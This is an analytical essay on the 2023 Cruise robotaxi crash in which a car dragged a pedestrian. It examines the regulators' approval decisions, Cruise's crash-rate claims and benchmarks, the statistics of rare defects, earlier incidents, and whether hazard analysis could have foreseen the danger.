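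The city asked the California Public Utilities Commission to restrict driverless taxis rather than ban them. It wanted Cruise's driverless service kept out of downtown and out of peak hours, and its fleet allowed to grow only in fixed steps. It also asked for new measures of readiness, with at least 30 days for the public to review them before any expansion. Los Angeles's transport department wanted Cruise to meet uniform performance standards first. The commission summarised these requests in its resolution on the expansion, along with 39 letters supporting Cruise, many from disability groups and business associations.

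San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, gave the bluntest warning at a hearing on 7 August 2023, when she said that driverless cars were "not ready for prime time". Her department, she said, had 55 written reports of interference by Cruise and Waymo, five of them from the previous weekend. She said that a fire can double in size in a minute, so a blocked engine might face a more dangerous fire and people in greater need of help. She said she was not against the technology, but feared that full authorisation would give the companies no reason to work with her department.

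Cruise responded with much larger numbers, recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's hearing transcript. It said its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times between 1 January and 18 July 2023 and had found their own way through in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, and that remote assistance had resolved all but 17 of the rest. By those percentages, cars still needed help in roughly 1,700 to 3,400 encounters. Cruise was measuring whether the car got through, so it might have counted a car that drove over a fire hose and carried on as a success.

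### How the CPUC weighed the warnings

Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and could offer free ones anywhere in the city at any time. It now wanted to charge for all of them. Prashanthi Raman, its vice president of global government affairs, stressed at the hearing that the commission was not voting on the number of Cruise cars on the road.

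The CPUC assessed the request on whether Cruise had the DMV's approval for the area and hours of its service, and a complete and reasonable Passenger Safety Plan. The plan had to cover eight subjects, such as protecting passengers from assault, helping them find the right car and handling their complaints. A company could therefore satisfy the CPUC without explaining what its car would do after hitting a pedestrian.

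The commission treated the city's protest as an ordinary comment because its rules did not let a protest reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy. Cruise had argued for this in February, and had added that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV. The commission agreed that the DMV had authority over whether the cars could drive safely, and declined to narrow the service or cap the fleet. It had never set a standard for past performance, so the city could not show that Cruise had failed one. The commission also dismissed the incidents the city cited as "anecdotes" and rejected a comparison of injury rates as statistically weak.

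The decision followed the commission's own rules but was hard to reconcile with its view of small incidents. The resolution describes minor incidents and near misses as possible "leading indicators" that could help regulators act before something serious happened, but the commission left new requirements to a later rulemaking.

The resolution also makes Cruise's record look better than it was. The commission wrote that no reported incident had caused bodily harm to passengers or the public. Yet the resolution's appendix includes the June 2022 left-turn crash, after which people in both cars received medical treatment, and a September 2022 collision in which a motorcyclist reported minor injuries. The commission may have meant only collisions under Cruise's deployment permit, of which the company had reported five, all without injury. If so, it should have said so, because the left-turn crash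 involved a driverless Cruise car and injured people.

On 10 August the commission approved both companies' requests (CPUC, 2023), after hundreds of people had given their views at the meeting. Alice Busching Reynolds, the commission's president, said the commission had to base its decision on the evidence and "on the proper scope of our authority" (SiliconANGLE, *Waymo Cruise cleared offer paid autonomous taxi services San Francisco*, 2023).

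Both votes were three to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who had co-presided at the August hearing, voted no because she wanted Cruise and Waymo to explain how they would keep their cars from interfering at emergency scenes. She asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November. Mission Local (2023) also reported that John Reynolds, who voted, had been Cruise's legal counsel from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself.

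If the others had agreed to wait, the dragging would have happened before they voted. But a delay might well not have prevented it, because the car was empty that night and Cruise already had permission to run free driverless rides downtown. The approval may have affected the odds indirectly, since Koopman says Cruise went on to scale up its operations.

### The DMV's fleet cut

On 16 August, San Francisco filed a motion asking the CPUC to suspend its approval, objecting that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning Department, 2023). The next day a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise car and injured its passenger, and the DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

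Cruise had told the August hearing that it ran roughly 300 cars in San Francisco at night and 100 by day, so half would be 150 and 50. Koopman describes the limit as "a sort of probation", during which Cruise kept planning to launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

The two state agencies reached opposite results within about a week, but they were judging different things. The CPUC had mostly heard about cars blocking streets and did not think it was responsible for how safely they drove. The DMV was responsible for that, and someone had just been injured. Its limit reduced the number of cars on the road, but the remaining cars kept the same collision software.

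### Did anyone warn about movement after a collision?

The closest warning the CPUC received was in a letter from the Los Angeles Fire Department, which Jarvis Murray, a city transport official, read aloud to the commissioners at the August hearing, three days before they voted. It listed incidents in San Francisco, including one in which a driverless car passed through emergency tape and caught electrical wires around its rooftop sensors. This was evidently the incident on Clay Street that March. The department presented it as a case of a car entering a closed street, and did not mention that the car had then pulled the wire uphill.

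The department also warned that driverless cars might have difficulty identifying pedestrians and cyclists and predicting what they would do. This warning was general enough to fit almost any collision with a pedestrian, including the October crash. It would not have led an engineer to ask what a car did after an impact.

Neither Nicholson, in her testimony, nor the city, in its protest as the CPUC summarised it, raised the danger of a person being trapped under a car. Outsiders had little chance of spotting this danger, because they could see a car stop or drive off but Cruise's rules for choosing between the two were not public.

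In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman argues that the many incidents with emergency crews were "ample warnings" that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver could have stopped the car from setting off again, even if the software had failed to. This is a better case that the record gave warning than any search for an exact prediction, because people can decide that a system still needs supervision without foreseeing a particular failure. However, Koopman made this judgement in 2024, after the crash had shown the danger of having no driver.

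### What Cruise knew about children and holes

Cruise knew about some hazards that its critics did not. On 6 November 2023, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on internal material about two of them. According to SFist's *Cruise Recalling Self Driving Robotaxis Nationwide Amidst Report Vehicles Had Safety Issues* (2023), Cruise knew that its cars had trouble driving safely around children and could not detect giant holes in the road, but had kept the cars in service.

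After one of the simulations involving children, Cruise concluded that it could not rule out that a driverless car "might have struck the child", according to Futurism. Cruise's documents also indicated that its cars might hit more children than an average ride-hailing driver would. While Cruise was working on the problem, its cars reportedly became worse at identifying children. No case is known in which a Cruise car hit a child.

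Cruise told The Intercept that it had the lowest tolerance for the risk of contact with children and gave them the highest safety priority. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who later criticised Cruise's account of the October crash, told The Intercept it was striking that managers had apparently seen such a memo and decided to "keep going".

404 Media connected the story to the video of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk that two women and two children were using. But the video can't show whether the software had recognised the children. The software might have identified all four people correctly and misjudged when they would be out of the way.

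As SFist and Futurism describe it, the internal material was about avoiding children and holes, not what a car did after hitting something. Better recognition of children would not have helped on 2 October, because the critical error was misjudging where the person was.

The documents show that Cruise could simulate rare encounters and judge how dangerous they were, so it could have examined what would happen if a car pulled over with somebody underneath.

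### Did anger over blocked streets shape the pull-over?

Koopman writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pull-over in response to criticism of cars that blocked traffic lanes. In his longer paper, he describes this as something "one can imagine". He cites no document or witness, and notes that the investigators Cruise hired gave no reason for the design beyond a wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

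Cruise's recall report gives some support to the idea that complaints pushed the company towards pulling over. Cruise explained there that its cars manoeuvred after a collision "to minimize safety risks and other disruption", so avoiding disruption was one of its aims. But Cruise had a commercial reason to want that even without complaints, because a taxi stuck in the road earned nothing and needed staff to collect it.

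The dates are harder to reconcile with Koopman's suggestion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2021 | Earliest production date of the recalled collision software |
| 29 November 2021 | San Francisco comments on Cruise's first application for regular driverless service |
| 5 April 2022 | A Cruise car blocks a fire engine, the earliest case in the fire department's file |
| 28 June 2022 | Nearly 60 Cruise cars lose contact with a server and stop |
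| 25 January 2023 | San Francisco protests against Cruise's expansion, citing 92 unplanned stops |
| 7 August 2023 | A judge asks why companies cannot move stopped cars remotely |
| 11 August 2023 | Ten Cruise cars block a street in North Beach |
| 2 October 2023 | A Cruise car drags a pedestrian while trying to pull over |

As an example of the criticism, Koopman cites a newspaper report on the North Beach stall, which came only seven weeks before the dragging. The affected software went back almost two years. If the defect was there from the start, a Cruise car could have pulled over with someone underneath it before most people in San Francisco had seen one stall.

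The October 2021 date does not rule out a later influence, though, because it marks when the affected subsystem began, not when Cruise chose each of its settings. Cruise changed its driving software repeatedly over the next two years. After the embarrassing summer of 2022, for example, engineers might have decided that a car should stay put only after more severe collisions, and the start date in the recall report would have been the same.

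Neither of the investigations Cruise commissioned settles whether complaints pushed it towards pulling over. Exponent discussed what Cruise intended the design to do, but that passage is blacked out in the published version. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, according to the report Cruise filed with the CPUC, but the design of the cars was outside the scope of its investigation.

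Cruise gave the CPUC four causes for the stalls that required it to retrieve cars, and none was a collision. An engineer told to unblock the streets would therefore have achieved far more by working on those causes than by changing how the software responded after a crash.

Pulling over also made sense for reasons unrelated to public anger. A car stopped in a lane can cause a second collision. California law requires a human driver whose collision has damaged only property to stop at the nearest place that will not impede traffic, while a driver who has injured somebody must stop at the scene. Cruise's two responses resemble that division. Its engineers may simply have been trying to make the car do what the law requires of a driver. If so, the weak point was relying on the software to classify the collision correctly.

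The state's rules for driverless cars do not seem to have forced Cruise to make its cars pull over. Even where the rules required a minimal risk condition, a car could reach one by stopping in its own lane. Koopman objects that engineers came to treat moving to the roadside as the safe option in general, though it may be dangerous after a collision.

Public pressure is least convincing as an explanation for why the car didn't wait. People were complaining about cars that blocked streets for many minutes, and sometimes for hours. On 2 October remote assistance connected within about five seconds, and waiting another minute while somebody checked the cameras would have added very little disruption. Koopman himself argues that a brief wait was justified whatever the public pressure.

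Firefighters did object to much shorter delays, but they asked for more human control. Robert Mason, the judge at the August hearing, similarly asked why a technician could not take over driving a stopped car. Matthew Wood of Cruise replied that remote staff could only guide the car or accept its proposals. Nobody in that exchange asked for a car that would decide by itself to drive away from a crash.

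The best evidence of whether complaints influenced Cruise would be dated versions of its tables setting out how cars should respond to different collisions, with the engineers' reasons for any changes. If the rule for side impacts was the same in October 2021 as in October 2023, complaints about blocked streets did not create it. They could still have discouraged Cruise from making the rule more cautious, since keeping more cars in the lane after a collision would have caused more of the stops people were complaining about.

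## Could Cruise's mileage and crash rate have revealed the danger?

While San Francisco complained about blocked streets and fire scenes, Cruise pointed to its crash rate. Its driverless cars had covered a million miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. In *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles*, Cruise said that, compared with human drivers in similar conditions, its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions overall, 92 per cent fewer in which they were the primary contributor, and 73 per cent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

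Cruise treated its car as the primary contributor to a collision if the car had contributed more to the outcome than the other party. It defined a meaningful risk of injury as one that called for a medical examination or treatment. Cruise's sensors could register the tap of a hand, so the company tried to compare only collisions that a human driver would have reported.

The cars had 36 collisions in those million miles. In five of them, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle touched a stationary Cruise car. Only one of the 36, the left-turn crash of June 2022, led to a reported injury. Cruise acknowledged that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power, but called it "compelling evidence" that driverless cars were already making roads safer.

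Five days before the dragging, Cruise raised its three figures to 65, 94 and 74 per cent in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023). The figures still covered the first million miles, but Cruise now used a higher estimate of how often human drivers crashed.

### The human benchmark

Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) led the study that produced the new estimate. Her team wanted a crash rate for ride-hail drivers on slow, dense city streets. UMTRI explained in *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) that national figures were unsuitable because they include only police-recorded crashes, and because national mileage data aren't detailed enough to separate city streets from other roads.

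The researchers studied 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. UMTRI monitored 1,149 cars, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) monitored 89 with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both groups, so the researchers could compare the crashes each institute detected and estimate how many each had missed. They estimated a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles.

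Cruise derived the other two benchmarks itself. It assumed that human drivers are the primary contributor to half of the crashes they are in. For the risk of injury, it counted the study's 66 more severe crashes, which involved a change of speed of about 5 mph or more.

The study was not independent of Cruise. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* states that General Motors and Cruise supported the study, that a General Motors subsidiary owned UMTRI's fleet, and that Cruise developed the statistical model that combined the two data sets. The model greatly affected the result, because UMTRI's fleet alone had 36.2 crashes per million miles and VTTI's had 50.5. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, suggest that the model may have counted some crashes twice when the two institutes' records did not quite match.

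Working backwards from Cruise's percentages gives roughly 23 collisions overall, two in which its car was the primary contributor, and three with a meaningful risk of injury. Cruise therefore seems to have dropped about 13 of its 36 collisions as too slight to compare. Counting all 36 would have reduced the claimed advantage from 65 to 45 per cent, and also using UMTRI's unadjusted rate would have removed it. Much of the advantage therefore came from decisions about what to count, although counting all 36 would be too harsh on Cruise, since some were probably taps that the instruments in the human drivers' cars would have missed.

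The figure for injury risk is more reliable in one respect, because the difference is unlikely to be luck. The benchmark predicts about 12 such collisions in a million miles, and Cruise had about three. However, the benchmark counted every crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist as one of these collisions, and Cruise's three cannot include all five people who touched its cars. Cruise may have had a good reason to leave some out, but it did not give one.

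Koopman, in *Cruise publishes a baseline for their safety analysis* (2023), objected that the benchmark was based on people driving leased cars for Uber and Lyft. They were largely young men, and almost a third were under 30, so they would probably crash more than the average driver. Koopman also saw no adjustment for weather, time of day or congestion. He thought the study could support a claim that Cruise was on track to meet its own safety criteria, but not a claim that Cruise had proved its cars safer than ordinary drivers.

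### What other researchers calculated

In May 2023, San Francisco reached the opposite conclusion from different data. Tumlin and colleagues counted four injury crashes in 789,976 miles between June and November 2022, including miles with a safety driver aboard. That is 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 6.3 times the national figure of 80 injuries.

The city's comparison had problems too. The national figure includes motorways and quiet rural roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, now provides a fairer local figure. In the San Francisco area in 2022, human drivers were in 1.39 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. Cruise's rate by the city's count was 3.6 times that, but it was based on only four crashes. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could have been anywhere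 from about 1.4 to 13 per million miles, and the bottom of that range matches the human rate.

Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former NHTSA safety adviser, compared Cruise, Waymo and Zoox with human drivers over the two years to November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported her results.

| Who calculated the rate | Cruise's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
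|---|---|---|
| Cruise | About 23, implied by its percentages | 64.9 (ride-hail) |
| Chen and Shladover | 58.6 and 63.9, under two permits | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Cummings | Up to about 30 | Nearly 14 (ride-hail), 2.24 (average driver) |

The estimates for human ride-hail drivers differ more than fourfold, largely because researchers learned about the crashes in different ways. Chen and Shladover relied on crashes that Uber had reported to the CPUC, and they acknowledge that drivers may not tell Uber about every scrape. Cruise had to report even very minor crashes to NHTSA, so the comparison makes its cars look worse.

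Chen and Shladover may also have overstated Cruise's crash rate by using too few miles. They counted about 727,000 miles from two CPUC programmes through August 2023, but Cruise had passed a million driverless miles that February. To find the crashes in one programme, they subtracted the other programme's crashes from all of Cruise's driverless crashes in the city. Some of the crashes they counted could therefore have happened on miles they left out. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether automated cars were safer than human drivers.

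Cummings did not consider her crash-rate comparisons statistically significant either, so she looked at what caused the crashes. In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes across the three companies, someone hit the driverless car from behind. She attributed many of these to the driverless cars braking for things that weren't there.

Teoh and colleagues took the most careful approach to minor crashes. They read the federal crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 112 driverless Cruise crashes, they judged that 27 would have been reported and another 14 might have been. They considered Cruise's car the primary contributor to six of those 41 crashes, and possibly to three more.

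They did not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had not published suitable mileage. The best available total is five million driverless miles by late October 2023, from GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024). Even SFCTA, the county's transport authority, had to cite media reports for its mileage figure. Dividing Cruise's crashes by that total gives roughly five to eight per million miles, compared with 2.7 for human drivers in the San Francisco area in 2023 and 2.4 for Waymo's driverless cars there that year. The comparison is rough because Cruise also drove in Phoenix and Austin, where human drivers crash more often, but it seems unlikely that Cruise's cars crashed much less than people do.

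The number of injuries was also rising by the summer of 2023. Koopman found 39 driverless Cruise crashes in the federal data for July and August, only eight of which were also in the DMV's data. Seven of the crashes missing from the DMV's data involved an injury or possible injury. One was the collision with the fire engine, for which the federal report listed the passenger's injury as serious. Cruise was driving many more miles by then, so the injury rate may not have risen. According to Cruise, another vehicle had run into its car in most of the seven crashes.

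### How likely was a clean record?

Whichever crash rate is right, it is a poor guide to a fault as rare as the one behind the dragging. After the crash, Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

If such collisions happen independently and at a constant rate per mile, the chance of having none is *e*⁻ⁿ, where *e* is about 2.718 and *n* is the expected number of collisions, which is the rate multiplied by the distance.

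| | If the rate is one per 10 million miles | If the rate is one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number in five million miles | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of none | 61% | 95% |
| Chance of at least one | 39% | 5% |
| Miles needed for a 95% chance of at least one | 30 million | 300 million |

If Cruise's estimate was right, its cars were more likely than not to drive five million miles without dragging or otherwise seriously endangering anyone in this way, even though every car had the defect.

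If Cruise had reached five million miles without such a collision, that record would have ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than one per 1.7 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of collisions would be three, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. Such collisions could therefore have been six times as frequent as the worse end of Cruise's estimate and still not have occurred in those five million miles.

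*Certified Control* (2021) cites a calculation that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills people less often than human drivers do. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method that also uses earlier evidence that a system is safe, and in one example needs only 69 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven far less than either distance, so the case for their safety had to rest mostly on design analysis and testing.

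Neither assumption behind the table is quite true. A car is more likely to hit a pedestrian on Market Street at night than on an empty suburban road, so the rate would have changed as Cruise expanded. It would also have changed as Cruise updated its software. *Certified Control* points out that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. The faulty subsystem was in use for two years, but Cruise kept changing other software that affected how often its cars hit something.

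### How good was Cruise's estimate?

Cruise did not publish the method behind its estimate, including how many miles of past driving it had searched, which situations it had simulated and how it had judged the risk of serious injury. The result would depend heavily on those choices. For example, simulating only pedestrians thrown from another car would give a lower rate than also including people who had tripped or fallen off a bicycle.

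Cruise finished reviewing the data on 23 October and had the estimate three days later. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits between those dates. The company had an obvious interest in describing the crash as a freak event, but it also gave the estimate as one of its reasons for pausing the whole fleet, so it can't have regarded the danger as negligible.

The crash itself is weak evidence that the true rate was closer to one such collision per 10 million miles than to one per 100 million. Cruise's chance of at least one in its first five million miles was 39 per cent at the higher rate and about 5 per cent at the lower. But one event cannot establish the rate, especially since nobody would have made the estimate if the crash had not happened.

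Even the lower rate would have mattered at the scale Cruise was aiming for. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Cruise's estimate implies that, over the same distance with the defect uncorrected, its cars would have had between 2 and 22 collisions with a risk of serious injury.

### Why a low crash rate could hide the defect

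At Cruise's most favourable rate, about 23 collisions per million miles, its cars would have had between 230 and 2,300 collisions for every one in which this defect endangered somebody. Nobody could have noticed such a small share in the total.

Besides rarity, another problem was that a crash rate counts collisions, while the defect affected what the car did after one. On 2 October, the Cruise car would have had one collision whether it stayed where it was or dragged the woman 20 feet. Correcting the defect would have made that collision much less harmful but would not have lowered the crash rate.

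Cruise's other two measures would not have been much more help. Cruise would probably have named the Nissan as the primary contributor, which would have excluded the crash from the figure it was proudest of. Its benchmark for injury risk relied largely on how much a collision changed a vehicle's speed, which does not capture the danger to a person trapped underneath afterwards. Teoh and colleagues argue more generally that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service safe.

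### Counting pull-overs instead of miles

The defect could do harm only if the car pulled over after a collision, so most of Cruise's five million miles could not have revealed it. The number of times a car had pulled over after a collision would have been more informative than the number of miles.

Neither Cruise's recall report nor NHTSA's closing summary included that number. The 112 driverless crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample provide a rough upper limit, though a car could also have pulled over after a contact too slight to report.

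Suppose Cruise's cars had pulled over after 60 collisions before 2 October, and nobody had been underneath. At 95 per cent confidence, that would rule out only a risk of dragging someone greater than about one in 20 pull-overs. Now suppose that in six of the 60 the car had hit a person or something it could not identify. For collisions of that kind, six harmless pull-overs would rule out only a risk greater than 39 per cent. An executive might feel reassured by five million miles without a dragging, but would probably ask for more tests after hearing that the cars had pulled over only six times after possibly hitting a person, even though none of the six went wrong.

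Sixty pull-overs would also be few enough for an engineer to check individually, by comparing the video of each collision with the point of impact the software had recorded. The engineer could then find a mistake without waiting for an injury. If the software got the location wrong in one pull-over in 20, the engineer would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error among the 60.

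That check would have worked only if the error also occurred in ordinary collisions. Sixty collisions with other vehicles, cones and kerbs might include nothing like a person lying in front of the car. Engineers would then have had to create that situation in simulation or with a dummy on a test track.

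## Was the dragging a new kind of failure or a new combination of known weaknesses?

Cruise's cars had shown most of the weaknesses behind the dragging before, one or two at a time and usually in only loosely similar forms. But no published account of an earlier incident describes the software making the critical error, which was to mistake a frontal impact for a side impact.

The table compares six classes of earlier incident with the seven links in the chain of events from the Nissan's impact to the dragging. An outcome match means the earlier incident had the same result as that link. A mechanism match means the same step in the software went wrong. A weakness match means only that the car struggled with the same kind of task, such as predicting where another road user would go. "Misreading an unusual scene" is too broad to count as a task, because it would produce a match in almost every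 cell. "None" means no published account shows a match, though Cruise's logs might.

| Earlier incidents | 1. Not expecting her in the lane | 2. Losing track of her | 3. Placing the impact on the side | 4. Choosing to pull over | 5. Map error | 6. Not waiting for remote assistance | 7. Not recognising a person underneath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | Weakness | Weakness | None | None | None | None | None |
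| Contacts with pedestrians | Outcome | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Stalls | None | None | None | Weakness | None | None | None |
| Clustering | None | None | None | Weakness | None | None | None |
| Emergency scenes | Weakness | None | None | Possible mechanism | None | Possible mechanism | None |
| Wires and hoses | None | None | Weakness | None | None | None | Outcome |

Ten of the 42 cells contain some kind of match, and six of those ten show only a weakness. Both possible mechanism matches come from one incident, on Vermont Street.

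### The doubtful cells

Stalls are hard to compare with the dragging because the October car moved when it should have stayed still. Many stalled cars stayed stopped until someone helped, while the October car started moving again without help, so the stalls don't match the dragging under link 6.

The dragging resembled the stalls in how the car's response was determined. Cruise had tied fixed responses to certain kinds of trouble. A car that lost its connection stopped, and a car that recorded a side impact like the one in October pulled over. Either response could be wrong for the surroundings, such as a street already full of stopped Cruise cars or a person under the car. But stalls would have been a poor warning of the dragging, because the obvious fix for them is to get cars moving sooner, which would not keep a car still after a collision and might make it more likely to move.

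In both the March 2023 bus crash and the October dragging, something dropped out of the sensors' view, but the software made nearly opposite errors. In March it relied too heavily on its estimate of a bus section it could no longer see, while in October it stopped tracking a person it had tracked for more than half a minute. Making the software rely less on its estimates of hidden objects would have helped with the bus but not with the pedestrian.

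The problem described in the hard-braking recall is closer to what happened in October. Cruise said in the recall that its sensors could become less precise when someone was very near the car, and in October the lidar had only the woman's leg in view just before impact. But the loss of precision was one of three possible causes of the hard braking, and Cruise did not say which crashes it explained.

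Two kinds of incident count as weaknesses under the first link because in both the software misjudged who was about to cross the car's path. In the left-turn crash, it wrongly predicted where a driver would go. Cruise's cars also sometimes braked too late near fire engines when a vehicle crossed in front of them. In October the software predicted better, but it did not use its predictions to work out where the Nissan might throw the woman.

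In August 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian at 1.4 mph. The outcome matches only the first impact in the October crash, not the dragging. Nobody has published an account of what the car did after the August contact.

Vermont Street is the most important doubtful case. In May 2023 a firefighter moved a device on the side of a Cruise car, the car's screens displayed a collision message, and the car drove on with the crew beside it. The incident would match links 4 and 6 in mechanism if the logs showed that the car pulled over on its own after contact with a person, but it would match neither if a remote adviser had guided the car. It does not match link 3 in either case, because the car would have been right to classify the contact as a side impact.

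The entry for wires and hoses under link 7 is based on the Clay Street incident, in which a Cruise car pulled a trolleybus wire uphill. The incident is worth including because an engineer asking how a car could detect that it was dragging something would have looked at the same signals the software misread in October. According to notes on the Quinn Emanuel report by the programmer and blogger Dan Luu, when one wheel spun against the woman's leg, the October car flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, treating the resistance as an equipment fault. Nobody was hurt on Clay Street, however, so a stricter reader could leave the cell empty.

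Clay Street is a weaker match for link 3, because the software there probably did not register a collision at all.

The map column is empty, but this is weak evidence that map errors were rare, because a firefighter or passer-by could not have seen that Cruise's map had the edge of a lane wrong.

On this evidence, the dragging was mostly a new combination of known weaknesses, several of which had been fairly harmless on their own. A car that loses track of someone it has hit does no further damage if it stays put, and pulling over after a scrape is usually the right thing to do. In this crash, the car misjudged where the impact had occurred, which led it to pull over after losing track of the pedestrian. That misjudgment has the least precedent in Cruise's earlier record.

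### The edge-case argument

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the crash an edge case when he and his chief operating officer, Gil West, decided about 15 hours later not to ground the fleet. An edge case is a situation at the limits of what engineers designed a system to handle. A month later, Cruise's recall report called the crash a "singular incident".

Cruise's staff had made a similar case internally. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman quotes them as saying that the pedestrian was "well past our lane of travel", and that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to speed up, hit her and send her back into that lane.

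Those are fair points about the first impact, but they don't cover the second movement, which required only that somebody be under the car. A person could end up there in many other ways. A cyclist might fall in front of the bumper, someone might be lying drunk in the road, or the Cruise car might knock a person down without another car hitting them first. Koopman also suggests a variation in which the woman sees the Nissan coming and runs back across the Cruise car's lane.

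How rare the crash looks depends on how much detail the description includes. A crash with the same red light, oncoming traffic and tumble over the Nissan's roof may never happen again, but the same is true of almost any crash described in that much detail. Safe Autonomy's *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), Koopman's first response to the investigation, describes the technical problem much more simply, saying that the car kept driving even though it had detected some sort of impact.

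Smith, the legal scholar, objects to another short description, "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because it leaves out the driver who fled and Cruise's failure to tell the public the truth. He is right that it is a poor summary of who was to blame, but it is more useful to engineers than the full story because they can test for that danger from many starting situations.

In its recall report, Cruise used the phrase "singular incident" but described the danger more broadly, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Such a collision does not require a second vehicle.

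Cruise expected such collisions to be rare by the standards of everyday driving, but they would not have been rare by the standards of road safety. Aleksandar Bauranov, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the US death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles. At the worse end of Cruise's estimate, one collision per 10 million miles, this defect alone would have caused ten dangerous collisions over the same distance. The two figures measure different things, since Cruise's covers collisions that risk serious injury and Bauranov's covers deaths. But a company that dismissed everything this infrequent would dismiss most of what kills people on the road. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe.

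Later events also make the crash look less unusual. Bauranov reports that eight months after the crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and began to pull over. The barrier was caught on the car, which pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. He adds that federal crash data show robotaxis continuing to move after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, but he does not say how often this happened or how often the movement made an injury worse.

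Waymo used different software, and its crash happened after Cruise's, so Cruise could not have learned from it. Still, the Waymo crash did not involve a second vehicle, a pedestrian or Cruise's collision detection subsystem. Pulling over after a collision therefore appears to carry its own risk, because something may be caught on or under the car.

### The ample-warning argument

Koopman comes close to the opposite view, that incidents at emergency scenes gave ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. He wrote this after the crash, but the argument is not purely hindsight, because others had made the broad judgement beforehand. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief, had said in August 2023 that driverless cars were not ready for prime time, and Genevieve Shiroma had voted against the expansion because of the incidents at emergency scenes.

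The incidents in which Cruise cars blocked fire engines were too vague a warning to draw anyone's attention to the choice between staying put and pulling over. People could have cited the same incidents as a warning if a Cruise car had run a red light, hit a cyclist or caught fire with a passenger inside.

The same warning applied to Waymo, whose cars were involved in 21 of the 68 incidents in the fire department's file. Waymo kept operating without safety drivers, and by February 2026, Bauranov writes, its cars had covered 200 million miles with two deaths, a somewhat better rate than human drivers have. Two companies are too few to prove much, but trouble at fire scenes evidently did not make a disaster inevitable.

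Koopman is more precise about the remedy than about the danger. A person in the driver's seat could have stopped the car whichever link had failed, but the same is not true of every kind of human oversight. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman imagines that the car had waited for instructions, and that an operator in Arizona had told it to pull over and then missed the signs that it was dragging someone. He uses the example to ask who would be to blame, but it also shows that waiting for remote assistance might not have prevented the dragging.

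Cruise's handling of the crash suggests that even if the car had paused, the operator might have let it go without checking whether anyone was underneath, in which case the pause would not have protected the woman. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor, relying on what remote assistance had reported, and did not reclassify it as major until two hours after the impact.

In an NPR interview with Dara Kerr after the crash, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings recalled discussions about which company would have the worst accident and said that "everyone knew it was going to be Cruise" (quoted in George Mason University's *NPR*, 2024).

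Her remark is more specific than Koopman's in that it names a company. But she reported the prediction after it had come true, and the quotation gives no date for those discussions. There were also few companies to choose from, and Cruise was expanding fast, so it was a plausible guess. She described Cruise's conduct as reckless but did not say its cars were likely to fail in a particular way, so a Cruise car hitting a full bus would have fit her prediction equally well.

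Koopman cites Cummings's commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report when he discusses the poor coordination between remote assistance and Cruise's crisis team. That failure came after the car had stopped.

### Could Cruise have foreseen the danger without a precursor?

An accident can be missing from a company's incident record and still be foreseeable. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for dangers that nobody has met yet. They start from something the system does, or from a harm they want to prevent, and work out how one could lead to the other. For Cruise's post-collision response, a simple version might have gone like this:

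1. List what the car can do after a collision. It can stay put or pull over.
2. Ask when each response would hurt someone. Pulling over would do so if a person were under the car, caught on it or lying just ahead.
3. Ask why the car might pull over anyway. It might misjudge what it had hit, where the impact was or how severe it was.
4. Ask what would prevent harm if it did. The car could stay put whenever it was unsure, for example, or wait until someone had checked the cameras.

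Nobody following these steps would have to imagine a Nissan throwing a pedestrian into the next lane.

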